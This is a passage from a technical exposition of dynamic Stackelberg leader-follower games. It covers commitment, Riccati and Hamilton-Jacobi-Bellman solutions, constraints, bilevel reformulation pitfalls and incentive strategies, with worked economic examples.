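Quadratic payoffs have linear derivatives, so with linear dynamics the follower's conditions are linear. They can be included in the matrix $A$, and the leader's problem remains linear-quadratic. Bellman's equation then maps quadratic value functions to quadratic value functions, so a finite matrix $P$ describes the whole solution. If the adjustment cost were $\gamma v^4$, the follower's condition would contain $v^3$, the law of motion for $x$ would be nonlinear, and no matrix $P$ would solve Bellman's equation.

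The follower's first-order condition identifies its best response because its profit is strictly concave in its own output path when $a_1$ and $\gamma$ are positive. For the leader, $Q+\beta B'PB$ and $P_{22}$ must be positive, since otherwise the two steps would find a minimum or a saddle point of its profit. In the example they are about 170 and 25,556. One has to check both after solving, because textbook theorems on this type of control problem usually assume that the leader's loss matrix $R$ is positive semidefinite, and here it is not.

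Most general theorems are for continuous time, where $P$ solves a differential equation. For a finite horizon, a 1973 result of Simaan and Cruz requires the weights in both cost functions to be non-negative, and strictly positive on each player's own action. It also requires a coupled system of Riccati equations to have a solution over the whole horizon. This can fail because a solution computed backward from the final date can blow up before it reaches the starting date.

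With an infinite horizon, the relevant Riccati equation is nonsymmetric, which makes it hard to solve. In *Solvability Condition for a Nonsymmetric Riccati Equation Appearing in Stackelberg Games*, Freiling, Jank and Kremer showed how to build the required solution from the solution of an ordinary symmetric equation. They assume, among other things, that the state settles down without any control and that the symmetric equation passes standard tests.

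*A New Feedback Form of Open-Loop Stackelberg Strategy* (Li, Teo and Zhang, 2022) reduces the finite-horizon problem, with every kind of quadratic cross term allowed in the payoffs, to three symmetric Riccati equations. These can be solved one after another, backwards from the final date, whereas earlier methods required solving coupled equations with conditions at both ends of the horizon.

Li and colleagues also call their strategy time-consistent, which is wrong for the committed plan. Their rule sets the leader's multiplier on the follower's costate to zero at every date, but in their own equations the multiplier starts at zero and then changes. The rule therefore gives the right action at the start, but a leader who kept using it would be starting a new plan at every instant.

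Feng, Hu and Huang (2024), in *Linear-Quadratic Two-Person Differential Game*, explicitly treat this multiplier as a virtual second state, which every restart resets to zero. Nobody can measure it, so the leader has to compute it alongside the physical state. A game with simultaneous moves has no such variable. In a zero-sum game satisfying their convexity conditions, the multiplier stays at zero, so the leader's plan remains optimal.

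### Random shocks

Yong (2002), in *A Leader-Follower Stochastic Linear Quadratic Differential Game*, extended the solution to games with continuous random shocks. In these games, an open-loop commitment can still depend on the shocks as they occur. For example, the leader in the duopoly could promise to produce less after a fall in demand, but it could not promise to respond to the follower's output.

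The order of the steps stays the same. *Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games under Convex Control Constraint* (2021) describes how Yong first derives the follower's Riccati equation for an arbitrary strategy of the leader. The follower's costate splits into a part proportional to the state and a remainder that captures the effect of the leader's future actions, much as the infinite sum does in the duopoly. The leader then controls two equations, one running forward from today's state and one running backward from the end. Yong derives a Riccati equation for the leader from these two equations.

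Bensoussan and colleagues shortened the procedure by using the follower's whole system of conditions as the leader's state equation. This produces both players' rules together and a Riccati equation of a different form.

If the shocks only add to the state, they change the players' payoffs but not the matrices in their rules. Yong's game is harder because the players' actions can also change the size of the shocks, so the rules have to account for risk. The game's coefficients can also be random, and its cost weights need not be positive definite.

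### Capacity limits and kinks

Real firms have capacity limits, and even one limit breaks the formula. Take the one-shot version of the duopoly, with the same demand and no adjustment costs, and suppose the follower's plant can produce at most 1.5. Without the limit, its best response to the leader's output $q_L$ is $2.5 - q_L/2$. With the limit it is

$$q_F = \min\{1.5,\ 2.5 - q_L/2\},$$

which has a kink at $q_L = 2$. When the leader produces less than 2, the follower runs at full capacity and does not react to small changes. The leader's revenue is then $q_L(7-2q_L)$, with a peak of 6.125 at $q_L = 1.75$. Above 2, the follower gives way as the leader expands, and the leader's revenue is $q_L(5-q_L)$, with a peak of 6.25 at $q_L = 2.5$. Between the two peaks, revenue dips to 6.

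A multiplier $\mu$ describes the kink exactly. It measures the extra profit that the follower would get from a slightly larger plant:

$$10 - 2q_L - 4q_F = \mu, \qquad \mu \ge 0, \qquad 1.5 - q_F \ge 0, \qquad \mu\,(1.5 - q_F) = 0.$$

The last equation is a complementarity condition. Either the plant has spare room and more room is worth nothing, or the plant is full. $\mu$ is 0.5 at the lower peak and 0 at the higher one.

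*Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints* (Ghosh and Reddy, 2026) extends this treatment to whole linear-quadratic games with a finite horizon. Each player has linear constraints that can involve the state and both players' actions, so the leader's announcement can restrict the follower's options, and the follower's response can make the leader violate its own constraints.

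Under two assumptions, the follower has exactly one best response to every feasible announcement. First, at least one announcement must leave it a feasible plan, and its set of feasible plans must always be bounded. Second, the Riccati equation for its unconstrained problem must have a solution that makes its cost strictly convex. The follower's first-order and complementarity conditions then identify the best response.

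Ghosh and Reddy subtract from the follower's costate the part given by the Riccati equation. They then eliminate the state and the costate, which leaves a quadratic problem in only the leader's actions and the follower's multipliers. Its global solutions correspond exactly to the equilibria of the game. Ghosh and Reddy do not prove that a solution always exists.

The remaining difficulty is in the complementarity conditions. If the follower has $c$ constraints in each of $K$ periods, there are $cK$ choices between "multiplier zero" and "constraint binding", and up to $2^{cK}$ combinations. One constraint per period over 30 periods allows about a billion. Ghosh and Reddy represent each choice by a binary variable and use a solver that discards groups of combinations when a bound shows that they cannot contain the best one. If the leader's cost is convex, such a solver can certify a global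 optimum. The user has to supply upper limits on the multipliers, and a limit that is too low could exclude the true solution.

Their example has two players who send traffic through two battery-powered relays over 30 periods. A desktop computer solved it in one second. When both relays start with the same charge, the leader sends about 64 percent of the traffic, compared with 50 percent when the players choose simultaneously. When the first relay has little charge, the leader reserves it, and the follower has to use the other one. In one such case, the leader sends 74.5 percent of the traffic.

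When the first relay has plenty of charge, the players carry equal amounts, but committing first still lowers the leader's cost and raises the follower's. The decrease approaches about 39 and the increase about 118.

### Nonlinear dynamics

If the dynamics are nonlinear, one can still replace the follower's problem with its first-order conditions, collect the equations for all dates and give the resulting program to a numerical solver. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) presents a modelling system that automates this replacement for problems written according to its rules. The complementarity conditions contain products of unknowns, which make the program nonconvex even if the rest of it is convex.

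The replacement is exact for global solutions if, for every action of the leader, the follower's problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition, meaning that some choice satisfies all the follower's constraints strictly. Convexity ensures that any point satisfying the first-order conditions is a best response. Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games*, prove that the replacement is exact under these conditions for one leader with any number of followers.

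One of their examples shows what happens when there is no room to spare. The leader chooses $a$ and wants it as small as possible. Each of two identical followers chooses $r$ and $s$ to make $r$ as small as possible, subject to $r^2 \le s + a$ and $r^2 \le -s$. No choice is feasible if $a$ is negative, so the leader's best choice is $a = 0$, where the followers must set $r = s = 0$. But the follower's first-order condition has the form

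$$1 + 2r(\mu_1 + \mu_2) = 0,$$

which cannot hold at $r = 0$. As $a$ falls towards zero the multipliers grow without limit, and at zero itself none exist. The program therefore excludes the true solution. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives examples of the same failure and of a program that has solutions, none of which solves the original problem.

Nonlinear dynamics usually violate the convexity condition, even when both players' payoffs are quadratic. The state is no longer a linear function of the follower's actions, so a cost that is convex in the state may not be convex in those actions. The follower's first-order conditions then hold at local optima and saddle points as well as at its best response.

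An example by the economist James Mirrlees shows how far wrong this can go. The leader chooses $u$ and wants to minimise $(u-2)^2 + (v-1)^2$, so it would like $u = 2$ and $v = 1$. The follower chooses $v$ to maximise

$$u\,e^{-(v+1)^2} + e^{-(v-1)^2}.$$

This payoff has one peak near $v = -1$ and another near $v = 1$. The follower prefers the peak near 1 if $u$ is below 1 and the peak near $-1$ if $u$ is above 1. The leader therefore does best at $u = 1$, where the follower is indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour by choosing $v = 0.96$. The leader's cost is about 1.00.

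The program built from the first-order condition finds $u = 1.99$ and $v = 0.90$ instead, with a cost of 0.01. This $v$ is a local maximum for the follower, so checking second-order conditions would not reveal the error. But the follower's best response to $u = 1.99$ is $v = -0.98$, which would give the leader a cost of about 3.92. The true optimum is not a stationary point of the program, as *A novel approach for bilevel programs based on Wolfe duality* (2023) notes, so a solver that started there would move away from it.

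*Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) applies the replacement to racing strategy, modelled as a dynamic Stackelberg game, and warns that the first-order conditions do not distinguish the follower's minima from maxima or saddle points. It mentions a remedy from earlier work, adding the follower's cost to the final program. Adding it to the leader's objective steers the solver towards better follower responses but also changes what the leader is optimising.

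Another way to rewrite the game avoids first-order conditions. Let $V(u)$ be the follower's best payoff when the leader plays $u$, and require the follower's payoff to be at least $V(u)$. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) notes that this version has the same local and global solutions as the original problem. In Mirrlees's example, it rules out the false solution. However, $V$ generally has kinks. It also generally has no formula, so a solver has to find the follower's global optimum each time it needs a value of $V$.

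Most solvers for large nonlinear programs are local, meaning they stop when no small change improves the objective. In the duopoly with the capacity limit, a solver that starts at $q_L = 1.5$ may well stop at 1.75 and miss the better peak at 2.5. The complementarity conditions cause two further problems.

Solvers usually rely on a regularity condition, which requires that a small step from any feasible point can make all the inequalities strict. A multiplier and the slack in its constraint can never both be positive, so the condition fails at every feasible point. *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (2019) concludes that a local optimum of the program therefore need not satisfy the usual stationarity conditions.

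The follower may also have several multipliers that support the same response, for instance when two of its constraints coincide. A solver may then stop because no small change helps at its current multiplier, although the leader could improve at another one. Chaipunya and colleagues show that, for convex followers satisfying Slater's condition, a point is a local solution of the game if it is a local solution of the program for every multiplier. They acknowledge that checking every multiplier is hard in practice.

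A leader can test a numerical plan by fixing its own schedule, solving the follower's problem again from many starting points, and checking whether any response gives the follower a higher payoff than the one in the plan. If one does, the plan rests on a response that the follower would not choose. If the follower's problem is convex, a single run is enough, and the leader then knows exactly what payoff its schedule will give, but not whether a different schedule would give more.

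## Leading one period at a time

Many leaders, unlike the one in the duopoly, cannot commit beyond the current period. In the feedback Stackelberg solution, the leader acts in each period, the follower sees the action and responds, and both know that the same thing will happen next period from whatever state results.

### Two value functions

Since nobody makes promises beyond the current period, the future matters only through the state. Let $W_t(x)$ and $V_t(x)$ be what the leader and the follower will earn from period $t$ onward when the state is $x$. At the end of the game they equal $G_L(x)$ and $G_F(x)$. If the leader has just played $u$, the follower's response is

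$$r_t(x,u) = \arg\max_v \big\{ g_F(t,x,u,v) + V_{t+1}(f(t,x,u,v)) \big\}.$$

The leader knows this function and solves

$$W_t(x) = \max_u \big\{ g_L(t,x,u,v) + W_{t+1}(f(t,x,u,v)) \big\}, \qquad v = r_t(x,u).$$

With $u^*$ for the leader's choice and $v^* = r_t(x,u^*)$, the follower's value is

$$V_t(x) = g_F(t,x,u^*,v^*) + V_{t+1}(f(t,x,u^*,v^*)).$$

These are the coupled Bellman equations. One has to compute the two functions together, backwards from the last period, because the leader's choice depends on the follower's value function, which depends on the leader's later choices.

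The leader's equation looks like the recursion that failed for a committed leader, but it works here because the leader announces no later actions that could affect today's response. In the tax game, it correctly gives zero revenue for a government without commitment.

Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), in *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution*, describe the same solution without any special notion of leadership. If each of the $T$ periods is split in two, with the leader moving in the first half and the follower in the second, the feedback Stackelberg outcome is an ordinary equilibrium of the resulting game with $2T$ stages. That game can have other equilibria. The follower might threaten to play its simultaneous-move action whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply is then its own simultaneous-move action. The recursion excludes this equilibrium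 because $r_t$ has to be the follower's best choice after every $u$.

### Two neighbours and a lake

Suppose two neighbours, a leader and a follower, share a lake that holds $x$ tonnes of silt. In each period the leader removes $u$ tonnes and the follower removes $v$, which leaves $x' = x-u-v$. Each neighbour's cost for the period is the square of what it removes plus the square of what is left, and each wants to minimize its total cost.

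In the last period the follower minimises $v^2 + (x-u-v)^2$, so it removes $v = (x-u)/2$. For every extra tonne the leader removes, the follower removes half a tonne less. The leader therefore minimises $u^2 + (x-u)^2/4$ and removes $x/5$. The follower removes $2x/5$, and $2x/5$ remains. The leader's cost is $0.2x^2$ and the follower's is $0.32x^2$. If they had moved at the same time, each would have removed $x/3$ at a cost of $0.222x^2$. The leader gains by removing less because the follower makes up part of the difference.

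Going back one period, leaving $x'$ tonnes costs the leader $1.2x'^2$ in all: $x'^2$ now and $0.2x'^2$ in the last period. It costs the follower $1.32x'^2$. In general, if these costs are $ax'^2$ and $bx'^2$, the two rules are

$$u = \theta x, \qquad v = \frac{b}{1+b}(x-u), \qquad \theta = \frac{a}{a+(1+b)^2},$$

and the coefficients for the period before are

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1+\theta, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = 1 + \frac{b}{1+b}(1-\theta)^2.$$

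This recursion is the one-dimensional form of the coupled Riccati equations that solve linear-quadratic games under feedback play. As it runs backwards, the leader's share $\theta$ falls from 0.2 and settles near 0.168. The table shows a two-period game that starts with 10 tonnes, under three assumptions about what the leader can do.

| | Leader removes | Follower removes | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
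|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move at the same time in each period | 3.55, then 0.97 | 3.55, then 0.97 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Leader moves first in each period | 1.82, then 0.70 | 4.65, then 1.41 | 18.2 | 38.0 |
| Leader commits to both amounts at the start | 1.67, then 0 | 5.00, then 1.67 | 16.7 | 41.7 |

If the leader can commit, it promises to do nothing in the second period. The follower, expecting no help later, works harder in the first. When the second period arrives, 3.33 tonnes remain, and the leader would rather remove 0.67 of them, which would cut its remaining cost from 2.78 to 2.22. A leader that moves one period at a time cannot make this promise, because the follower knows the leader will help later, and its cost is about 1.6 higher as a result.

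Başar and colleagues still think the feedback solution describes many economic situations better. A rule or institution may require one party to announce its decision first without enabling it to announce all its later decisions in advance. A fixed schedule also cannot adapt to shocks, whereas the coupled recursion works for games with random disturbances if it averages over next period's possible states.

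In some games, including Xie's tax model, the leader loses nothing by being unable to commit. Martín-Herrán and Rubio, in *On Coincidence of Feedback and Global Stackelberg Equilibria*, identify a class of continuous-time games in which a regulator that chooses afresh at every moment gets the same outcome as one that announces its rule at the start and keeps to it.

### Shrinking the period

In continuous time the state follows $\dot x = f(t,x,u,v)$, and the Bellman equations become a pair of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations. The follower's response to the leader's current action is

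$$r(t,x,u) = \arg\max_v \Big\{ g_F(t,x,u,v) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(t,x,u,v) \Big\},$$

and the two value functions satisfy

$$-\frac{\partial W}{\partial t} = \max_u \Big\{ g_L(t,x,u,v) + \frac{\partial W}{\partial x} f(t,x,u,v) \Big\}, \quad v = r(t,x,u),$$

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = g_F(t,x,u^*,v^*) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(t,x,u^*,v^*).$$

Moving first helps the leader only if $r$ changes with $u$, and when periods are short, $r$ may barely change. If a period in the lake game lasts $h$ and the neighbours choose rates of removal, the follower's rate falls by $bh/(1+bh)$ for each unit the leader adds to its own rate. With $b=1$, the fall is 0.5 when $h=1$, 0.09 when $h=0.1$ and 0.01 when $h=0.01$. The follower responds because the leader's work has left less silt, but the leader can remove little silt in a short period. As $h$ approaches zero, the response disappears,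 and the leader gains nothing by moving first rather than at the same time as the follower.

The same happens in any continuous-time game in which $u$ and $v$ enter $f$ and $g_F$ only in separate, additive terms. Rubio (2003), in *On the Coincidence of the Feedback Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria*, surveyed economic applications and found that the two solutions coincide in a good number of them. For one class of games they coincide whichever player leads.

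Leading can still be an advantage when the players' actions multiply each other. In the model of Başar and colleagues, workers claim a share $u$ of output and capitalists invest a share $v$ of the rest. Bargaining over a larger claim destroys some output. The capitalists do best to invest everything if they value new capital more than consumption, and nothing otherwise. The size of the workers' claim does not affect this choice, so the workers gain nothing by leading. But the workers' best claim depends on how much the capitalists will invest, so the capitalists can gain by leading.

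Suppose output is $1-u^2/2$, the workers' claim $u$ lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and both sides value a unit of new capital at 0.9 units of consumption. If both sides move simultaneously, the capitalists invest nothing and the workers claim 0.7, which gives the workers 0.53 and the capitalists 0.23. If the capitalists first announce that they will invest everything, the workers cut their claim to 0.2. The workers' payoff then rises to 0.90 and the capitalists' to 0.71. Başar and colleagues show that both sides also gain in continuous time when the capitalists lead.

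### Paying for a retailer's advertising

A product of the same sort appears in a model with an explicit solution, from He, Prasad and Sethi (2009), *Cooperative Advertising and Pricing in a Dynamic Stochastic Supply Chain*. A manufacturer sells through a retailer and pays part of the retailer's advertising bill, which is known as cooperative advertising. The manufacturer leads by setting a wholesale price and the share $\phi$ of the bill that it will pay. The retailer then sets the retail price $p$ and an advertising effort $q$, which costs $q^2$.

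The state $x$ is the share of the market that knows the product. It follows

$$dx = \big(\alpha q\sqrt{1-x} - \delta x\big)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dz,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well advertising works, $\delta$ is the rate at which people forget, and $dz$ is a random shock. Sales are $x D(p)$. Write $R(x)$ and $M(x)$ for the retailer's and the manufacturer's value functions. The retailer's best effort is

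$$q = \frac{\alpha R'(x)\sqrt{1-x}}{2(1-\phi)}.$$

The subsidy multiplies the retailer's cost, so the retailer reacts to it at once, however short the period. The manufacturer weighs the extra awareness against its share of the bill and chooses

$$\phi = \frac{2M'(x) - R'(x)}{2M'(x)+R'(x)},$$

or zero if this is negative. It subsidises the retailer only if an extra customer is worth more than half as much to the manufacturer as to the retailer.

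The square root is what makes the value functions simple. Suppose both are straight lines in $x$, with slopes $\beta_R$ and $\beta_M$. The effort is then proportional to $\sqrt{1-x}$, so its cost $q^2$ and its effect $q\sqrt{1-x}$ are both proportional to $1-x$. Sales are proportional to $x$, because the price enters demand as a separate factor. That also makes the pricing problem the same at every date. Every term in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations is therefore linear in $x$, the guess is right, and only the slopes remain to find:

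$$(r+\delta)\beta_R = m_R - \tfrac{\alpha^2}{8}\beta_R(\beta_R+2\beta_M), \qquad (r+\delta)\beta_M = m_M - \tfrac{\alpha^2}{16}(\beta_R+2\beta_M)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate, and $m_R$ and $m_M$ are the two firms' profits when the whole market knows the product. The random shocks drop out because the value functions are linear, so their second derivatives are zero. If advertising worked in proportion to $1-x$ instead of its square root, the effort cost would contain the square of $(1-x)R'(x)$, and a polynomial guess for $R$ would produce a polynomial of twice its degree.

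For example, suppose demand is $D(p) = 1-p$ and production costs nothing. The wholesale price is then 0.50, the retail price is 0.75, and the manufacturer earns twice the retailer's profit. The two slope equations imply that the manufacturer pays between 50 and 60 percent of the advertising bill, and that this share is closer to 50 percent when advertising is more effective.

The manufacturer would like to promise a lower wholesale price next year, because that would make each new customer worth more to the retailer and so increase advertising now. But next year the manufacturer will want to charge 0.50 again, and the retailer's slope $\beta_R$ already reflects that.

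The linear structure also holds when retailers compete. The version with retail competition in He (2011) reduces to algebraic equations that one can solve explicitly or, in some cases, numerically. In *Co-Op Advertising in Dynamic Retail Oligopolies*, He, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2012) find that the value functions are linear in the retailers' market shares and that the subsidy rate is constant over time.

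### A rule that later selves keep

The standard derivation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman pair solves the game with short periods and lets their length go to zero, but whether those solutions converge has long been an open problem. In April 2026 Lü and colleagues derived the equations differently for linear-quadratic games. Their leader announces a rule $u = \Theta x$, and the follower plays its best response to the whole rule. The rule is a closed-loop equilibrium if the leader cannot gain at any date by changing it for a vanishingly short time, given that the follower would play its best response to the changed rule.

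This leader wants to influence the follower through its future actions, as a committed leader does, but it accepts only a rule that it would not want to change later. Lü and colleagues prove that the resulting Riccati equations are those of the feedback solution. They present this as a justification of the limiting argument. The result shows that the equations describe an equilibrium in their own right, but it does not show that the short-period solutions converge to that equilibrium.

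Their formula for the follower's rule also shows when leadership matters in these games. In one dimension, let the size of the random shocks be $cx + d_Lu + d_Fv$. For each extra unit of $u$ the follower changes its action by

$$-\frac{d_L d_F P}{\rho_F + d_F^2P},$$

where $P$ is the coefficient in the follower's quadratic value function and $\rho_F$ the weight on its own effort. If all four numbers are 1, the follower cuts back by half a unit, to limit the risk that the leader has just added. Unlike the response in the lake game, this one does not fade as the period shrinks, because the variance of the shocks and the running costs shrink at the same rate. If either player's action leaves the shocks unchanged, the response is zero.

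As in the open-loop case, the Riccati equations may have no solution over the whole horizon. Earlier existence results required a short horizon or shocks that the players' actions do not affect. Lü and colleagues prove that a solution exists over any finite horizon in three cases. Two of these cases, one with a single state variable and one with several, assume that the follower's action does not affect the shocks. The leader then has no advantage, and the equations are those of a game with simultaneous moves. Only the third case, with one state variable and a follower whose action always affects the shocks, covers a leader who gains by moving first.

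### Games in which the follower's response jumps

In a stopping game, each player decides only when to end a process. *Stackelberg stopping games* interprets one as a project in which a sponsor leads and a developer follows. Suppose the developer gets 2 by leaving at date 0, 3 if the project runs to date 2, and 1 if the sponsor ends it at date 1. The sponsor gets 3 by ending the project at date 1, 2 if it runs to date 2, and at most 1 if it stops at date 0. If the sponsor can commit to continuing until date 2, the developer stays and the sponsor gets 2. Without commitment, the sponsor would end the project at date 1, so the developer, foreseeing this, leaves at date 0 and the sponsor gets at most 1.

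Over an infinite horizon, a time-consistent rule for the leader may not exist, even if the leader can randomise. The follower either stops or continues, and a tiny change in the leader's rule can flip that choice. The paper proposes adding a small reward for randomness to the follower's payoff, so that the follower's probability of stopping changes smoothly with the leader's rule. An equilibrium then exists, and it is nearly an equilibrium of the original game if the reward is small enough.

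Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria* that in ordinary feedback games, too, the last mover's best response can jump even if every player's costs are convex, and the player who moves before it may then have no best action. A solution exists if every player's rule is continuous and the choices lie in a closed and bounded set.

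### Nonlinear games with constraints

Outside the linear-quadratic form, the value functions usually have no formula. A learning algorithm can estimate them from play, or one can tabulate them on a grid, but a grid with 20 points for each of eight state variables has about 26 billion entries. Li and colleagues instead approximate the solution near a single path of play. Their method handles any number of players who move in a fixed order, nonlinear dynamics, and constraints that involve several players at once.

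It starts from a guess, such as the path that results when nobody steers or accelerates, and then repeats the following steps.

1. Near the current path, replace the dynamics and constraints by linear approximations, and each player's Lagrangian (its cost combined with its constraints, weighted by their multipliers) by a quadratic one. The result is a linear-quadratic game whose first-order conditions agree with those of the true game near the path, apart from one simplification in the players' rules described below.
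2. Solve that game backwards from the last period, and within each period from the last mover to the first. This gives a linear rule for how each player reacts to the state and to the players who have already moved.
3. Use these rules to compute a Newton step, the change that would satisfy all the first-order conditions if the approximation were exact. Shorten the step until it reduces the remaining error enough and keeps all multipliers and slacks positive.

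The complementarity conditions put kinks in the players' rules. An interior-point method smooths these kinks by replacing the condition "multiplier times slack equals 0" with "multiplier times slack equals $\epsilon$". Once the error is small, the algorithm lowers $\epsilon$ and solves again, starting from the path it has reached.

As a simplification, the algorithm ignores the curvature of the players' rules. To account for it exactly, the algorithm would need the second derivative of the next mover's rule, the third derivative of the one after that, and so on through all the later moves. In linear-quadratic games with constraints, the curvature vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, except at the kinks, but in nonlinear games it may not. Li and colleagues say the resulting error is hard to bound, and that the algorithm could in principle settle on a different rule from the true one.

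They tested the method on two cars whose lanes merge into one, over 20 time steps. Each car has a two-dimensional position, a speed and a heading, and controls its acceleration and turning. The leader's objective is to move into the merged lane and match the other car's speed, while the follower's is mainly to keep its heading straight. The cars must keep a safe distance, stay on the road and finish at the same speed. From ten random starting points, the average error fell steadily at each value of $\epsilon$. In one run the initial guess sent the leader off the road, but by the sixth iteration both paths satisfied the constraints. The test is small and does not compare the method with other solvers on the same problem.

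According to the convergence theorem, each iteration reduces the error by at least a fixed amount while the error is large. Once the error is small, it shrinks exponentially. The theorem assumes that the Newton equations always have a solution of bounded size, that their coefficients do not change too fast, and that ignoring curvature distorts them only slightly. In a nonlinear game, these conditions have to hold at every approximation the algorithm makes, which the user cannot check in advance. The speed of convergence also depends on how long a step the algorithm can take without making a multiplier or a slack negative.

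A common approach in robotics needs less computation. It solves for an open-loop plan, carries out the first step and then solves again, but it does not reliably approximate the feedback solution. Li and colleagues give an example in which, under the feedback solution, the leader first moves to the origin and the follower comes after it. Under repeated open-loop planning, the leader stays where it is and waits for the follower to approach.

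Even when the algorithm converges, it finds only a path that satisfies the first-order conditions. If the path also satisfies a condition on second derivatives, it is a local equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by a small change in its action. A player may still gain from a larger change, as the follower did in Mirrlees's example.

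## Commitments that react to the follower

The leader in the duopoly could bind itself for the whole game but could not react to the follower's output, while the leader at the lake could react to the silt that was left but could commit only for the current period. A leader that can both react and bind itself for the whole game is often much better off.

In the tax game, the best fixed rate is 1/2 and raises 1/4. Suppose instead that the government observes the investment $k$ before it collects, and announces at the start that it will charge 1/2 if $k = 1$ and take everything otherwise. The firm earns $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$ if it invests 1, earns 0 if it invests nothing, and loses $k^2/2$ if it invests any other amount. Under the usual tie-breaking convention it invests 1, and the government collects 1/2. If the government charged 0.49 instead of 1/2 when $k = 1$, the firm would earn 0.01 and strictly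 prefer to invest 1.

The government collects half of an investment of 1, which is the whole surplus, since investment creates a surplus of $k - k^2/2$ and this is never more than 1/2. A government that promises a fixed rate of 1/2 and then breaks its promise also collects 1/2, but this is a coincidence, because it does so by taking all of an investment of 1/2.

The reacting rule needs a stronger commitment than the fixed rate. Once the firm has invested 1, the government could take all of it, so it would gain 1/2 by breaking its word, compared with 1/4 under the fixed rate. The firm can easily believe the threat to take everything, because a government that is free to choose always sets the rate at 1, but the promise to leave the firm half is hard to believe.

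A commitment that makes the leader's action depend on the follower's is an incentive strategy. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, stress that the leader is the player who announces its strategy first, even if it acts last. Others call games with such strategies reverse or inverse Stackelberg games. In their survey *Reverse Stackelberg games, Part II*, Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) describe an application in which a road authority announces how its toll will vary with the traffic.

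### Why the leader cannot simply optimise

Suppose the government looks for the best smooth schedule $\tau(k)$. The firm's first-order condition is

$$1 - \tau(k) - k\,\tau'(k) - k = 0.$$

With a fixed rate, the term in $\tau'$ is zero and the government chooses one number. With a schedule, it chooses a whole function, and the slope of that function affects how much the firm invests. Changing the schedule at an investment level the firm currently avoids can also make the firm jump to that level.

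In general, the leader's cost depends on its rule evaluated at the follower's response, and that response depends on the entire rule. The usual analysis of such composed functions is "not very fruitful", according to *Phenomena in inverse Stackelberg games, part 2* (2009). The general problem is also strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016) show this in *Optimal affine leader functions in reverse Stackelberg games*, using the fact that the general problem contains the ordinary Stackelberg game, since a fixed action is a constant rule.

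One workaround is to allow only rules with a few parameters, such as linear ones, and optimise the parameters. This gives the best rule of that type, but a different type might do much better.

### Choosing the outcome first

Ho and colleagues recount that researchers long considered closed-loop Stackelberg games difficult, even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and no noise. Three groups independently solved them in the late 1970s, and several of the solutions gave the leader its first-best value.

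In the method Basar and Olsder explain, the leader first solves its problem as if it controlled both players. No strategy can do better than this solution. The leader then looks for a rule that agrees with the solution and makes the follower's part of it a best response. If such a rule exists, it is optimal, and the leader doesn't have to work out how the follower would respond to every other rule.

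Take a single period in which both players minimise costs, and let $(u_L^d, u_F^d)$ be the outcome that the leader wants. Try a straight-line rule through that point, which the literature calls affine:

$$u_L = u_L^d + B\,(u_F - u_F^d).$$

The follower's cost $J_F(u_L, u_F)$ now depends on $u_F$ directly and through the rule. It has no reason to make a small change at $u_F^d$ if the two effects cancel:

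$$\frac{\partial J_F}{\partial u_F} + B\,\frac{\partial J_F}{\partial u_L} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = -\,\frac{\partial J_F/\partial u_F}{\partial J_F/\partial u_L},$$

with both derivatives taken at the desired outcome.

For example, suppose the follower minimises $u_F^2 + (u_L-1)^2$ and the leader minimises $u_L^2 + (u_F-1)^2$. Each wants to choose 0 itself and wants the other to choose 1. If the leader fixes its action, the follower chooses 0 whatever that action is, so the leader's best choice is also 0, and its objective is then 1.

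The leader's first-best outcome is $u_L = 0$ and $u_F = 1$, which costs it nothing. There $\partial J_F/\partial u_F = 2$ and $\partial J_F/\partial u_L = -2$, so $B = 1$ and the rule is

$$u_L = u_F - 1.$$

The follower now minimises $u_F^2 + (u_F - 2)^2$ and chooses 1. The leader's action and cost are then both 0, while the follower's cost rises from 1 to 2. If the follower still chose 0, the leader would respond with $-1$ and the follower's cost would be 4.

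In the $(u_F, u_L)$ plane, the outcomes the follower likes at least as well as the desired one form a disc around the follower's ideal point. The leader's rule is the line tangent to this disc at the desired outcome. The line touches the disc only there, so every other point on it is worse for the follower.

### Reacting across periods

In a dynamic game, the leader can use the state to find out what the follower did. Zheng and colleagues give a linear-quadratic example, and its two-period version needs only simple algebra. The state starts at $x_0 = 21$ and moves according to

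$$x_1 = x_0 + u_0 + v_0, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + u_1.$$

The leader chooses $u_0$ and $u_1$, and the follower chooses $v_0$. Apart from a constant, the leader's cost is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2u_0^2 + 2u_1^2 + v_0^2$, and the follower's is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + u_0^2 + u_1^2 + 3v_0^2$. Both players want to bring the state close to zero, but the follower's effort adds less to the leader's cost than to the follower's own.

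If the leader controlled everything, it would choose $u_0 = -5$, $v_0 = -10$ and $u_1 = -2$. The state would go from 21 to 6 to 4, and the leader's cost would be 210, compared with 254 under the best fixed schedule. Announcing the actions $-5$ and $-2$ would not produce this first-best outcome, because the follower would respond with $-6$ instead of $-10$.

But the leader can describe its last action in many ways that agree when $x_1 = 6$:

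$$u_1 = -2 + s\,(x_1 - 6).$$

The leader chooses the slope $s$ so that $-10$ is the follower's best response. Setting the derivative of the follower's cost to zero at that point gives $-60 + 12 - 4s + 8(1+s) = 0$, so $s = 10$. If the follower falls one unit short, the leader's last action changes by ten units. The follower's cost is quadratic with its minimum at $-10$, so the follower chooses $-10$, and the leader's cost is 210.

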